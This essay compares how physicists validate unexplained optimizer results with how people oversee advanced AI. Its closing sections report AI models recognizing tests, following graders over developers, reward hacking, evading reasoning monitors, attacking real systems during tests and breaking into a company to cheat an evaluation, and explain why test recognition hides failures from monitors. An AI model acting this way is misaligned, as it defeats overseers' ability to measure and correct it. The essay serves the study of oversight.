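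Tritium in the fuel decays into helium, which should lower the yield as a target ages. Lees and colleagues fired one target three days after filling it and a similar one after eight days. Their model predicted a 13 percent drop in yield, and they measured 14 percent. Random differences between OMEGA shots can change the yield by about 10 percent, so the close agreement in this pair is partly luck. The model also fit two targets aged for 45 and 90 days, where the effect was much larger.

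The term for beam size was more surprising because it disagreed with detailed simulations. In the best shots, the laser beams were slightly narrower than the target. The fitted model estimated that this reduced yield by 35 percent, while simulations of the same shots showed almost no loss. Lees and colleagues concluded that the simulations were missing some physics, possibly in how the laser beams exchange energy with one another. The fit alone can't confirm this, because anything that changed together with beam size in the past shots could have produced the same trend. But it gave physicists a specific disagreement to investigate, which the original formula had not.

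### Letting an expert choose between shots

Physicists at Tri Alpha Energy, a fusion company in California, could not agree on a single score to optimize. Their C-2U machine held a plasma for a few thousandths of a second, and a good shot had to be hot, stable and safe for the equipment. In *Achievement of Sustained Net Plasma Heating in a Fusion Experiment*, Baltz, Trask and colleagues (2017) had an expert judge the shots. They called their method the Optometrist algorithm because it works like an eye test in which a patient compares two lenses.

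The group first reduced more than a thousand machine settings to fewer than 30 combined settings. The algorithm changed these at random, starting from a reference shot, and the machine ran with the new settings. The expert then compared measurements from both shots. If the expert judged the new shot better or about the same, it became the next reference. Accepting equally good shots lets the search move between settings that perform about equally well and makes it less likely to stop at a local optimum. The algorithm took larger steps after the expert accepted a shot and smaller ones after a rejection.

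The expert could also change the goal. The group first tried to keep the plasma stable for longer, but the operator noticed that the total energy rose briefly in some shots, and the group started looking for more of these. A program with a fixed cost function for stability would have ignored them. The expert could also reject settings that gave an excellent plasma but seemed likely to damage the machine.

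In the best shot, the plasma gained energy overall for a time, at more than 0.1 megawatts, which had never happened on the machine before. Typical shots lost 0.6 to 1 megawatt. At 1.5 milliseconds the ions were 84 percent hotter than in a typical shot, but the plasma was about 30 percent less dense, so its energy per unit of volume was only about 18 percent higher.

The group repeated the shot once on the same day and twice three days later, and the energy rose each time. They also repeated a similar, earlier shot more than ten times. These repeats make a lucky reading very unlikely, even though the group had picked the best of more than 1,800 shots.

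Baltz and colleagues did not know in advance what physics could produce this result. Afterward, they compared the ways the plasma could lose energy. The losses from escaping particles and radiation had not changed, and the ions conducted little heat, so they concluded that heat conduction by electrons had fallen by about half. They left a complete energy balance for later work, and their analysis doesn't explain why the conduction fell or which settings caused the drop. An ablation of the settings, singly and in pairs, would have helped identify the ones responsible.

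The expert's judgment was also limited as a safety check. Baltz and colleagues point out that an expert may not recognize a dangerous combination of settings until after the machine has run with it. In that case, the expert could only stop the search from continuing in that direction after the shot. The group also did not run an automatic or purely random search for comparison, so it is unclear how much the expert's choices contributed to finding the new kind of plasma.

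## Is reliability enough without understanding?

Scientists disagree about whether a reproducible but unexplained result, like the one at Tri Alpha Energy, is complete. Some trust it if it keeps working under scrutiny. Others want to know why it works, partly because they can't otherwise tell when it will stop working.

### The case for reliability

In *AI's black box problem* (Physics World, 2026), Malone interviewed David Sutherland, a theoretical physicist at the University of Glasgow who cares more about whether researchers can trust and reproduce a model's outputs than about whether they can interpret every internal feature of the model. Admir Greljo, a particle theorist at the University of Basel, applies the same idea to machines that might one day do research alone, since people could still repeat the machines' calculations and test their predictions.

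In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend a philosophical version of this position, computational reliabilism. Nobody can check every step of a large computer simulation, so if belief required such a check, scientists could believe almost none of the results. They argue that a person is justified in believing a result if it came from a reliable process, meaning one that gives true results most of the time. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a good espresso from a reliable machine makes another good cup more likely, even if the drinker doesn't know how the machine works, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is just luck.

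Researchers still have to show that the process is reliable, and Durán and Formanek describe four kinds of evidence. Researchers can test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match measurements. They can compare models built in different ways, look at how well similar methods have worked before, and ask experts whether the assumptions and results are reasonable. In one comparison of models, two very different simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak, although their estimates of the number infected differed by 5 to 10 percent. The predicted timing was therefore unlikely to be an accident of how either model was built.

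*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the position to machine learning and warns that accuracy alone does not establish reliability. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals, and it was right about 95 percent of the time. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, so it had not just memorized the photographs. Durán still considers the network unreliable, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions that a face does not show. A reliabilist can therefore reject an accurate result, but only by knowing something about the subject.

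### The case for understanding

Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle physics experiment and every chemical reaction. The oracle would be perfectly reliable and would transform technology, but they think scientists would still want to know how it arrived at its predictions, because understanding is itself a goal of science.

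Krenn and Champion take their account of understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who hold that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognize without an exact calculation. For instance, a physicist who understands evaporative cooling can say that lowering the trap walls too quickly will waste atoms, without first calculating how many. Because the criterion concerns what someone can do rather than a feeling of insight, it applies in principle to machines too, but it is hard to apply in practice because a computer calculates everything. Krenn and Champion therefore turn it into a test of teaching, in which the machine has to explain an idea well enough for a person to learn it. They admit that this test is too cumbersome for large-scale use.

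Krenn's early program MELVIN shows what understanding can add to a working solution. It combined standard parts such as crystals and beam splitters in simulation to design experiments that would entangle photons, or put them in a shared quantum state. According to Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived*, MELVIN took a few hours to find a design that four physicists had failed to find in months.

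In 2016, MELVIN produced a design with so much entanglement that Krenn suspected a bug. He eventually realized that the photons' paths overlapped so that nobody could tell which crystal a photon had come from. Physicists had used this technique in simpler experiments in the early 1990s, and once Krenn's group recognized it, they could generalize it immediately. One of the new designs uses four crystals and four detectors, and interference can make either all four detectors click or none. A team in China, working with Krenn, later built it on a chip and collected data for more than 16 hours. The physicists would not have thought of this experiment from knowing only that MELVIN's original design worked.

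Understanding why a control strategy works can also help physicists predict when it will fail. If the elliptical field in the Oxford condensate experiment compensates for misaligned coils, it should stop helping once physicists align them. They could not predict this from the field's past success alone.

### A gravitational-wave detector designed by a program

Krenn later used a similar approach to design detectors for gravitational waves, which are ripples in space-time from events such as colliding black holes. The LIGO observatory in the United States detects them by comparing laser light from two arms, each 4 kilometers long. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used a program called Urania to look for better layouts. They scored the resulting designs in a simulator, not in operating detectors.

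The search started from grids of mirrors and beam splitters with up to several hundred adjustable values. Making a mirror fully transparent removes it from the layout, so the program could create new layouts by adjusting these values. The search used about 1.5 million hours of processor time and produced 50 designs that beat the baseline, a proposed LIGO upgrade called Voyager. The researchers had also tuned all of Voyager's settings, more than 50, by computer for each task, so the higher scores came from the new layouts and not just from better tuning. The best general-purpose design was up to 4.2 times as sensitive as the tuned baseline.

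In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Rana Adhikari, who had helped optimize LIGO, said the program's early designs were an incomprehensible mess. His group simplified the best ones by ablation, setting each mirror to its most or least transparent and keeping the change if sensitivity hardly dropped. They still needed months to understand one design, which sent the light around an extra three-kilometer ring before it reached the detector. They concluded that the ring probably reduced quantum noise using principles that Russian physicists had identified decades ago but nobody had tried in an experiment.

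Krenn and colleagues explain the role of a three-kilometer filter cavity in the general-purpose design. Laser light pushes on the mirrors, and random changes in its brightness shake them, which hides low-frequency gravitational waves. The shaking also changes the phase of the light in a way that depends on the brightness. The filter cavity shifts each frequency by a different amount, so the disturbances in brightness and phase largely cancel at the detector. Kimble, Vyatchanin and others published a scheme of this kind, called variational readout, in 2001.

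To support the comparison, the group calculated how strongly brightness fluctuations reached the detector. The design suppressed them at every frequency, as variational readout should. Unlike the older scheme, it also sent a little light from the cavity back into the interferometer. In the simulator, this returning light improved the sensitivity at 30 cycles per second by a factor of 1.4 compared with a completely sealed cavity.

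Accounts conflict on how well the group understood its designs. In 2023, Krenn and colleagues wrote that they had identified the working principles of several designs. In the 2026 essay, Krenn and Champion write that after half a year of analysis the group had failed to understand why the designs worked. *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, reports that many of the tricks are still "completely alien" to the researchers. The accounts may differ partly because the group explained only three simplified designs in detail. Krenn and Champion may also be applying a stricter standard of understanding. Physicists could know what each part of a detector does and still need the simulator to predict how the whole detector would respond to a change.

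The search also exposed two weaknesses in the score. The simulator calculated the sensitivity at 100 frequencies. With fewer, the program found designs with very narrow resonances exactly at the tested frequencies, which scored well but were not useful detectors. The score for the main comparisons left out thermal noise, which comes from the random motion of atoms in the mirror coatings. When the group calculated this noise for the simplified designs, they found that designs with short cavities had unacceptably high levels. They raised the minimum cavity length from 10 centimeters to 5 meters, which allows a wider beam and so reduces the noise, and optimized again. Even so, physicists would need better mirror coatings to take full advantage of the general-purpose design at low frequencies.

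Repeating the simulation would have revealed neither weakness. The physicists needed to understand resonances and mirrors to find the weaknesses, but they didn't need to understand the new designs.

Later searches are faster but still depend on simulators. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025), Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues used a neural network to propose designs and the slower simulator to check them. Within hours, they had better designs than a direct search found in five days. The sensitivity formula in *ADAPT for Science* (2026) includes quantum noise and two kinds of laser noise, but not thermal noise.

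### How much explanation each use needs

Duede (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that scientists can safely use an opaque network to find ideas if they justify those ideas in some other way. In one example, mathematicians who suspected a link between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots trained a network to predict an algebraic property from geometric ones. The network was right about 78 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance, and three geometric quantities contributed most to its success. The mathematicians used these quantities to guess a formula, found counterexamples, revised the formula and proved a theorem. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so it holds even though nobody can interpret the network. The thulium physicists used their optimizer in much the same way. Its stalled searches suggested a hypothesis, which they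 tested by changing the magnetic field.

Duede is stricter when scientists treat the network's output as the finding itself or base an important decision on it. Duede thinks that good performance on past data usually doesn't meet a science's standards in those cases, and that no established theory of knowledge provides a substitute for looking inside the network. Durán disagrees because the evidence for reliability can also include scientific theory, expert knowledge and replication.

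Durán's position is more convincing for control strategies than for many other outputs, because physicists can often measure directly whether a strategy works. A doctor may not learn for years whether a network's diagnosis was right, but absorption measurements showed that the trap's 63 unexplained settings produced a denser cloud. An explanation would add little to that evidence. Physicists need more only if they want to say why the settings work or whether they would work elsewhere.

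How much evidence is needed also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Inductive risk is philosophers' term for the danger of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) argues that when this risk is higher, a model needs both stricter testing against the world and more transparency. A good track record is enough for routine use of an atom trap, where a mistake wastes a few seconds, but a tokamak engineer has much more reason to ask what could make a controller fail.

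Making a model more transparent does not automatically explain the phenomenon. Sullivan (2019) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to understanding is usually a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. For example, the maps that explain tearing predictions on DIII-D still need this kind of evidence.

### Programs that write general rules

Krenn's group has tried to make its programs' solutions easier to understand. MELVIN's successor, THESEUS, represents an experiment as a graph, a set of points joined by lines. It then removes points and lines until any further deletion would spoil the result. Krenn and his colleagues could understand these graphs almost immediately, while MELVIN's designs had taken them days or weeks to understand.

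A related program, PyTheus, found a simpler way to entangle photons that had never interacted. Krenn was at first convinced that it was wrong, but a separate mathematical analysis confirmed the design. Quanta Magazine reports that a team in Nanjing built the experiment in December 2024 and that it worked.

Arlt, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models*, went further and looked for rules that cover a whole family of experiments. They illustrate this with polygons. A drawing of a heptagon solves one problem, but going forward and turning by 360/N degrees, N times, draws a regular polygon with N sides for any N.

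The group generated 56 million random examples, each pairing a short Python program with the quantum states that its experiments would produce. Calculating the states from a program is easy but the reverse is hard, so they trained a language model to write programs for given states. They then gave it the first three states of a family, with four, six and eight photons, and had it write a program to design experiments of any size.

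| Best program for each family | Families |
|---|---|
| Correct for the three given sizes and the larger sizes tested | 6 |
| Correct for the three given sizes but not for larger ones | 6 |
| Wrong for at least one of the given sizes | 8 |

Physicists already knew rules for four of the six successful families, and the other two were new. One of the new rules produces states in which no two neighboring particles are both excited, the pattern that the Rydberg blockade creates in neutral atoms. The programs are readable, so physicists can see which group of parts repeats as the experiment grows. In AlphaGalileo's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics*, Krenn describes this as getting the system to express what it has learned as reusable rules.

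A readable program can still be wrong or contain useless parts. One program worked only for the three given sizes and added crystals that did not contribute to the quantum state, like the accidental wiggles in an optimized laser pulse.

### What a good record says about new conditions

Of the 12 programs that were correct for the three given sizes, only half worked at larger sizes. The two sides disagree about how much physicists can infer from such a record. Arlt and colleagues point out that any finite list can continue in more than one way, so success on the given sizes could not settle what would happen at larger ones. Further testing did help, however, because every program that was correct for ten photons was also correct for the larger states tested. Reading the program could provide a different kind of evidence by showing whether its pattern should continue at untested sizes.

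The same problem limits the statistical evidence from repeated runs. If a strategy succeeds in n independent runs without a failure, physicists can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below f, where

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05.

For 300 runs, f is about 1 percent. This figure applies to later runs only if they are done under the same conditions. If a tenth of them are done under new conditions where the strategy might always fail, the overall failure rate could be nearly 11 percent.

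Reliabilists accept this limit. Durán and Formanek expect a reliable process to remain reliable only in a similar situation, and Durán adds that some algorithms may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommends cancer treatments, had success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgments. Foreseeing this would have required knowing which differences between hospitals mattered. That takes some understanding, though much less than a full account of how the program works.

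An explanation can also fail outside its range, as happened in simulation when the LQR controller for EXL-50U used a model from the wrong shot. Physicists therefore have good reason to test a strategy under new conditions whenever they can produce them, even if they think they understand it.

Sometimes experimenters can't test a prediction directly, as with the OMEGA group's forecast for the much larger National Ignition Facility. Until someone fires the larger laser under the assumed conditions, confidence in the forecast has to come from understanding how the physics changes with scale.

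## What carries over to the oversight of advanced AI

AI systems now prove theorems, write software and carry out long tasks on computers, often in ways that people can't follow. Their overseers have much the same problem as a physicist with an unexplained laser pulse. Researchers have tried versions of several laboratory checks on AI systems, but other checks carry over mainly by analogy.

| Laboratory check | Counterpart for an AI system | Support |
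|---|---|---|
| Measuring the result a second way | Proof checkers and expert review of graded work | Used on real AI output |
| Trying a method on a known answer | Giving a checker papers or models with known faults | Experiments |
| Simplifying a working solution | People rewriting an AI-found proof or algorithm | Individual cases |
| Ablation | Switching off or turning down parts of a network | Experiments on language models |
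| Testing under disturbed conditions | Training an opponent to make the system fail | Experiments in the game of Go |
| Keeping one measurement out of the tuning | Never training a model against one of its monitors | Mostly analogy |
| Handing over control in stages | Recording an AI agent's actions before allowing any of them | Mostly analogy |
| Forecasting before the test | Publishing a new model's expected behavior before testing it | Mostly analogy |

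### Checking a proof before understanding it

Mathematics allows the strictest kind of second measurement. Mathematicians can write a proof in the programming language Lean, and a program then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check works the same way whether a person or a machine found the proof, and whether or not anyone understands it.

In November 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-generated proof of a conjecture by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. It compares two numbers calculated from a square table. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n-by-n table, a computer can find the determinant with a number of additions and multiplications that grows like a fixed power of n. Valiant conjectured that no fixed power is enough for the permanent. Anthropic's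 proof shows that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as

exp[c (log n)^(4/3)],

where c is a positive constant. Since n^k equals exp(k log n), this eventually overtakes every fixed power k.

The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the Lean code certifies the proofs more strictly than a journal normally would. But he could describe only their outline, and did not yet know how they get around one of the known obstacles to such proofs. In this case, the proofs were checked before they were understood, and the check did not depend on understanding them.

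Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. People have to read the statement and its definitions, which is usually far less work than following the proof. Physicists do a similar job when they check a cost function. A formal check would have caught the wrong sign in the Quantum Moves code, because the derivative the code was supposed to calculate has an exact definition.

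### When the grader is wrong

Few tasks have such an exact definition of success. Researchers usually check model-written code by running tests on it. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of tasks, contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. The model receives the project's code and a description of the problem, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies tests the model has not seen. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers helped choose the problems, and three people reviewed each one.

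The tests were still unreliable. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. About a third of the audited problems had tests that required details of one specific solution. In one case, the tests called a new function by a name that appeared nowhere in the problem description, so a correct fix with any other name failed.

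OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4 percent does not apply to the whole set. Even if the other 362 problems were sound, the roughly 82 faulty ones would make up 16 percent of the total. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 percent, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

The scores also had a fault in the opposite direction. Models had seen some of the problems and their solutions in training, so a better score could come from memory instead of skill. OpenAI found that one model had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model recalled a parameter from the project's release notes. The tests required that parameter, but the task description didn't clearly ask for it. Epoch AI cuts off network access and deletes each project's later history so that a model can't look up the answer,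 much as Tranter and colleagues collected deflected light so that their optimizer couldn't gain from losing it. Epoch AI's precautions don't remove what a model already learned in training.

Tests can also pass work that people would reject. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers to review AI-written fixes that had passed the automatic tests (*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026). The maintainers would not have accepted many of them into their own projects. The review covered only three of the benchmark's 12 projects and 95 of its 500 problems, but it was an independent measurement by people who know what a usable fix looks like.

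Replacing a faulty measure may not solve the problem. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended a newer set of tasks, SWE-bench Pro, but in July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30 percent of those tasks were broken too.

Physics benchmarks for AI have had the same problem. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026) reports that when physicists reviewed the questions, reference answers and grading of six benchmarks, most of the audited answers that had been marked wrong reflected faults in the benchmark. After the physicists corrected some flawed questions and removed others, one model's score on one benchmark rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent, though part of that rise may come from grading a different set of questions.

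These errors made the models look worse than they were. For oversight, a grader that passes bad work is more dangerous, especially if the system can try many times. Suppose, in an invented example, that a grader wrongly passes 5 percent of bad solutions. If a system submits 20 independent bad solutions to the same task, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Training on the grader's verdicts adds to the problem, because it favors whatever the grader wrongly accepts. Training policies on learned plasma models similarly rewarded them for exploiting the models' errors.

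Experts can't review everything AI systems produce, so some checking has to be automatic, and the automatic checkers must themselves be tested. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many known errors AI checkers found in research papers that evaluate public policies. The best checkers had found about 30 percent eighteen months earlier. They found about 83 percent in February 2026, and one model found 99 percent in July.

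This is the same idea as giving an optimizer a setting connected to nothing, since in both cases the right answer is known beforehand. The 99 percent figure applies to papers with a single error of a kind the economists had listed, so it does not show how well the checker would do on kinds of error they had not listed. A useful checker must also avoid false alarms, which Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured with an earlier model.

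### Simplifying and learning from an AI's answer

Once people know an answer is right, they can try to make it easier to understand. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, 2026) does this with an algorithm for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Computer scientists had looked for decades for a method that uses no random choices and takes time proportional to the size of the network, and the best earlier method came extremely close to that speed.

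In a passage that Aaronson quotes, the three computer scientists wrote that AI had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified the result carefully before simplifying and clarifying it. The order matters because a neat account of a wrong algorithm would make the mistake more convincing. Krenn's group also simplified its detector designs but could check the simpler versions only in a simulator, whereas computer scientists can prove again that an algorithm works after simplifying it.

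People can sometimes state the main idea of an AI's proof very briefly. One old problem is to find the fewest colors needed to color a plane so that no two points one unit apart share a color. In 2018, Aubrey de Grey showed that four are not enough, using a network of 1,581 points. In 2026, OpenAI released a proof, checked in Lean, that five are not enough either.

The AI did not find a larger network by clever searching, although the computer scientist Bill Gasarch had assumed it did, as he writes in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (2026). Gasarch summarizes the argument this way: if some coloring with five colors works, then a coloring whose regions satisfy a weak measurability condition also works, but no coloring of that kind exists.

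Mathematicians already knew about measurable colorings, which must have made the idea easier to recognize. Krenn had a similar advantage with MELVIN's overlapping photon paths. Experts succeeded in both cases, so we can't tell from them how often an AI's solution will be this easy to summarize.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested more directly whether people can learn from a superhuman program. The program, AlphaZero, had learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. The researchers developed a method for extracting concepts from its network and choosing positions that illustrate them. Four top grandmasters became better at solving these positions. The paper concludes that some of what AlphaZero encodes may be new to people but still learnable.

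This comes close to the teaching test that Krenn and Champion proposed for scientific understanding. With only four players, though, practice at this kind of puzzle could explain some of the improvement. Grandmasters who practiced on similar positions without the extracted concepts would make a good comparison. The players were also able to learn the concepts that the group extracted, but that is weak evidence about any concepts the method missed, which an overseer of an AI system would worry about most.

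### Ablation inside a language model

Researchers can change the inside of a neural network more precisely than physicists can change an atom, and they can repeat the same input as often as they like. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used these advantages to investigate why a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, sometimes withheld correct answers. The model correctly answered all 129 of their two-choice questions. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1 percent, about what guessing would give.

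The group traced the errors to an internal feature associated with refusing requests, which reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. Turning this single feature down restored accuracy to 93 percent, recovering 45 of the 52 percentage points lost. This is strong evidence that the feature matters in this narrow task, but the result is preliminary and doesn't rule out other changes that would have worked as well.

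A model's knowledge of facts is harder to locate. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, switched off neurons, the small units that make up a network, and usually had to change many of them before a model got a fact wrong. Single removals can again mislead here, since a researcher who switched off one neuron at a time might conclude that none of them mattered.

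The neurons involved in a fact generally represented related concepts, so the facts were spread out but still readable. One neuron, for example, helped produce the name "John" for both the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program. An automatic description of what makes that neuron fire did not mention the name, but the researchers found the connection by looking at what the neuron adds to the model's output.

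Surrogate models also have a counterpart in AI oversight. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents two networks trained to describe a language model's internal activity. One turns the activity, a long list of numbers, into ordinary text. The other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the text alone. Training rewards both networks for accurate reconstructions.

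The text can score well without being true. The networks might reconstruct the numbers well from a description that misleads a human reader, just as an optimizer can find a good cooling sequence with a poor surrogate model. The group therefore checked its main findings with other methods. It also tested the tool on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave in a known way. AI agents that used the tool investigated this model better than the baselines did.

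None of this fully explains a large model. Anthropic's interpretability team long hoped to break a model into understandable parts and describe how they produce its behavior. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change, which Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). To help monitor models in use, Anthropic's team already uses tools that translate their internal activity into text, but it does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defense.

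Like the condensate groups, these teams now try to answer particular questions about a system without explaining all of it. That may be enough to find the cause of a known problem, but it gives much weaker grounds for saying a model has no other problems.

### An opponent that looks for failures

A test is much harder to pass when an opponent chooses the conditions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program that won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human.

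The adversarial program won by leading KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well. Most often, KataGo failed to protect a ring-shaped group of stones. Human experts could learn the trick and use it without a computer. KataGo's record against strong players had not revealed this weakness, because strong players had no reason to create such positions.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses: training the program on positions built by hand to resemble the attack, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and changing the type of network. Some stopped the old attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring-shaped trick, so understanding the weakness was evidently not enough to remove it.

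These experiments support deliberately searching for failures instead of relying on good average performance. They can't show how common such weaknesses are in other AI systems. Go also makes the search unusually easy, since the attacker can play as many games as it needs and the rules determine who won. Failing to find a weakness is weak evidence that none exists, because a better attacker might succeed.

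### A subject that can recognize a test

Every laboratory check assumes that the atoms behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing them. Overseers can't assume this about an AI model. Suppose that a model would misbehave in a fraction q of real situations, recognizes a test with probability r, and always behaves well when it does. The tests will then show a failure rate of only

q(1 − r).

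If q is 2 percent and r is 90 percent, the failure rate in tests is 0.2 percent, and 300 tests have a 55 percent chance of producing no failures. If none fail, the formula for repeated runs would put the failure rate below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, although the real rate is 2 percent. More tests of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.2 percent rate.

Researchers have found some evidence that models recognize tests. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, their tool showed cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as an evaluation, but its output didn't mention this. Overseers who read only the output would have underestimated r.

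The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, had the same difficulty when it replayed a test in which a model had attacked a real software project. Its paper *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that newer models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. They may have attacked less because they had improved, because they recognized the test, or both. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) also reports more signs of test recognition than in the previous model and, in some tests, more success at evading monitors that read the model's reasoning.

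Training can also teach a model to aim at its grader's approval. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of an OpenAI model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions did what the grader wanted more often. A laboratory optimizer also pursues its score, but it has no information about who set the score or what they really wanted, whereas a language model can have this information and still follow the grader.

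Looking inside the model may help, because it doesn't rely on what the model writes. Lindsey considers this increasingly urgent, since newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend). Simple detectors can pick up the signal while the model is working.

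Such a detector is useful only while the signal accompanies the behavior. If developers trained a model to keep the signal low, the detector would become part of the cost function, and the model might learn to misbehave without setting it off. The Google group that tuned a quantum processor avoided this problem by measuring the logical error rate separately and not using it to tune the pulses. AI developers could similarly keep some monitors out of training. This is a sensible precaution, but the quantum experiment can't show that it would be enough for a system that recognizes when someone is watching.

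### Actions, costs and goals outside the laboratory

A laboratory optimizer can change only the settings that physicists connect to it. The learned policy on DIII-D could not command more than the power supply's full voltage, whatever its network calculated. AI agents with access to computers can take actions that nobody listed beforehand, so their limits depend on whether the surrounding software works as its operators believe it does.

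Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which models entered real organizations' systems during tests built by an outside company. The models were told that they were working in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet. Checking the actual connection, instead of relying on the instructions, could have exposed the error.

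Anthropic first had an AI agent scan about 141,000 records for these cases. The agent found three of the incidents, but Anthropic later discovered that the search had missed a group of records containing the fourth. A wider search of about 481 million records flagged 9.2 million for review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, and found no further cases of similar severity. This is reassuring, but Claude may share some blind spots with the models it reviews because they belong to the same family. The 25 plasma networks also risked sharing blind spots, because they were all trained on one set of records.

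In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to weak security, and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Goodfire describes another incident, in July 2026, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face to find out how to cheat on an evaluation. An atom trap's optimizer might exploit a flaw in the detector, but it can't search for one outside the laboratory.

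In most of the laboratory experiments, failures also did little harm, often wasting only seconds. An AI agent that breaks into another organization's computers harms other people. Rare, serious failures are hard to rule out by testing. To be 95 percent confident that a failure rate is below one in a million, an overseer would need about 3 million independent runs without a failure, all under the conditions of real use.

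Physicists could also usually measure the result they wanted, such as the number of cold atoms. For many AI tasks, such as advising a government or planning a research program, people may disagree about what a good result is or learn only years later whether they got one. A second instrument cannot resolve this if nobody can say what it should measure. The expert who compared shots at Tri Alpha Energy faced a milder version of this problem. AI developers also train models on people's choices between answers, and a person may prefer an answer that merely looks better.

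Some laboratory practices could still reduce the risk. On MAST Upgrade, new software first ran during live shots with its commands recorded but not carried out. Operators could do the same with an AI agent and review its proposed actions before giving it more access. The plasma behaved normally whether or not the new software controlled the coils. An AI agent, however, may be able to tell that its commands have no effect, and behave differently once they do. The fallback controllers used in fusion also need enough time to act, and an agent that works much faster than its human supervisor may not give them that time.

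Forecasting results in advance, as Wang, Pau and colleagues did before their tokamak shots, would carry over more easily. Before testing a new model, developers could publish how often they expect it to break its instructions, cheat on a task or recognize a test, with a range for each figure. A surprisingly low rate of bad behavior would need explaining as much as a surprisingly high one, since the model might have recognized the test.
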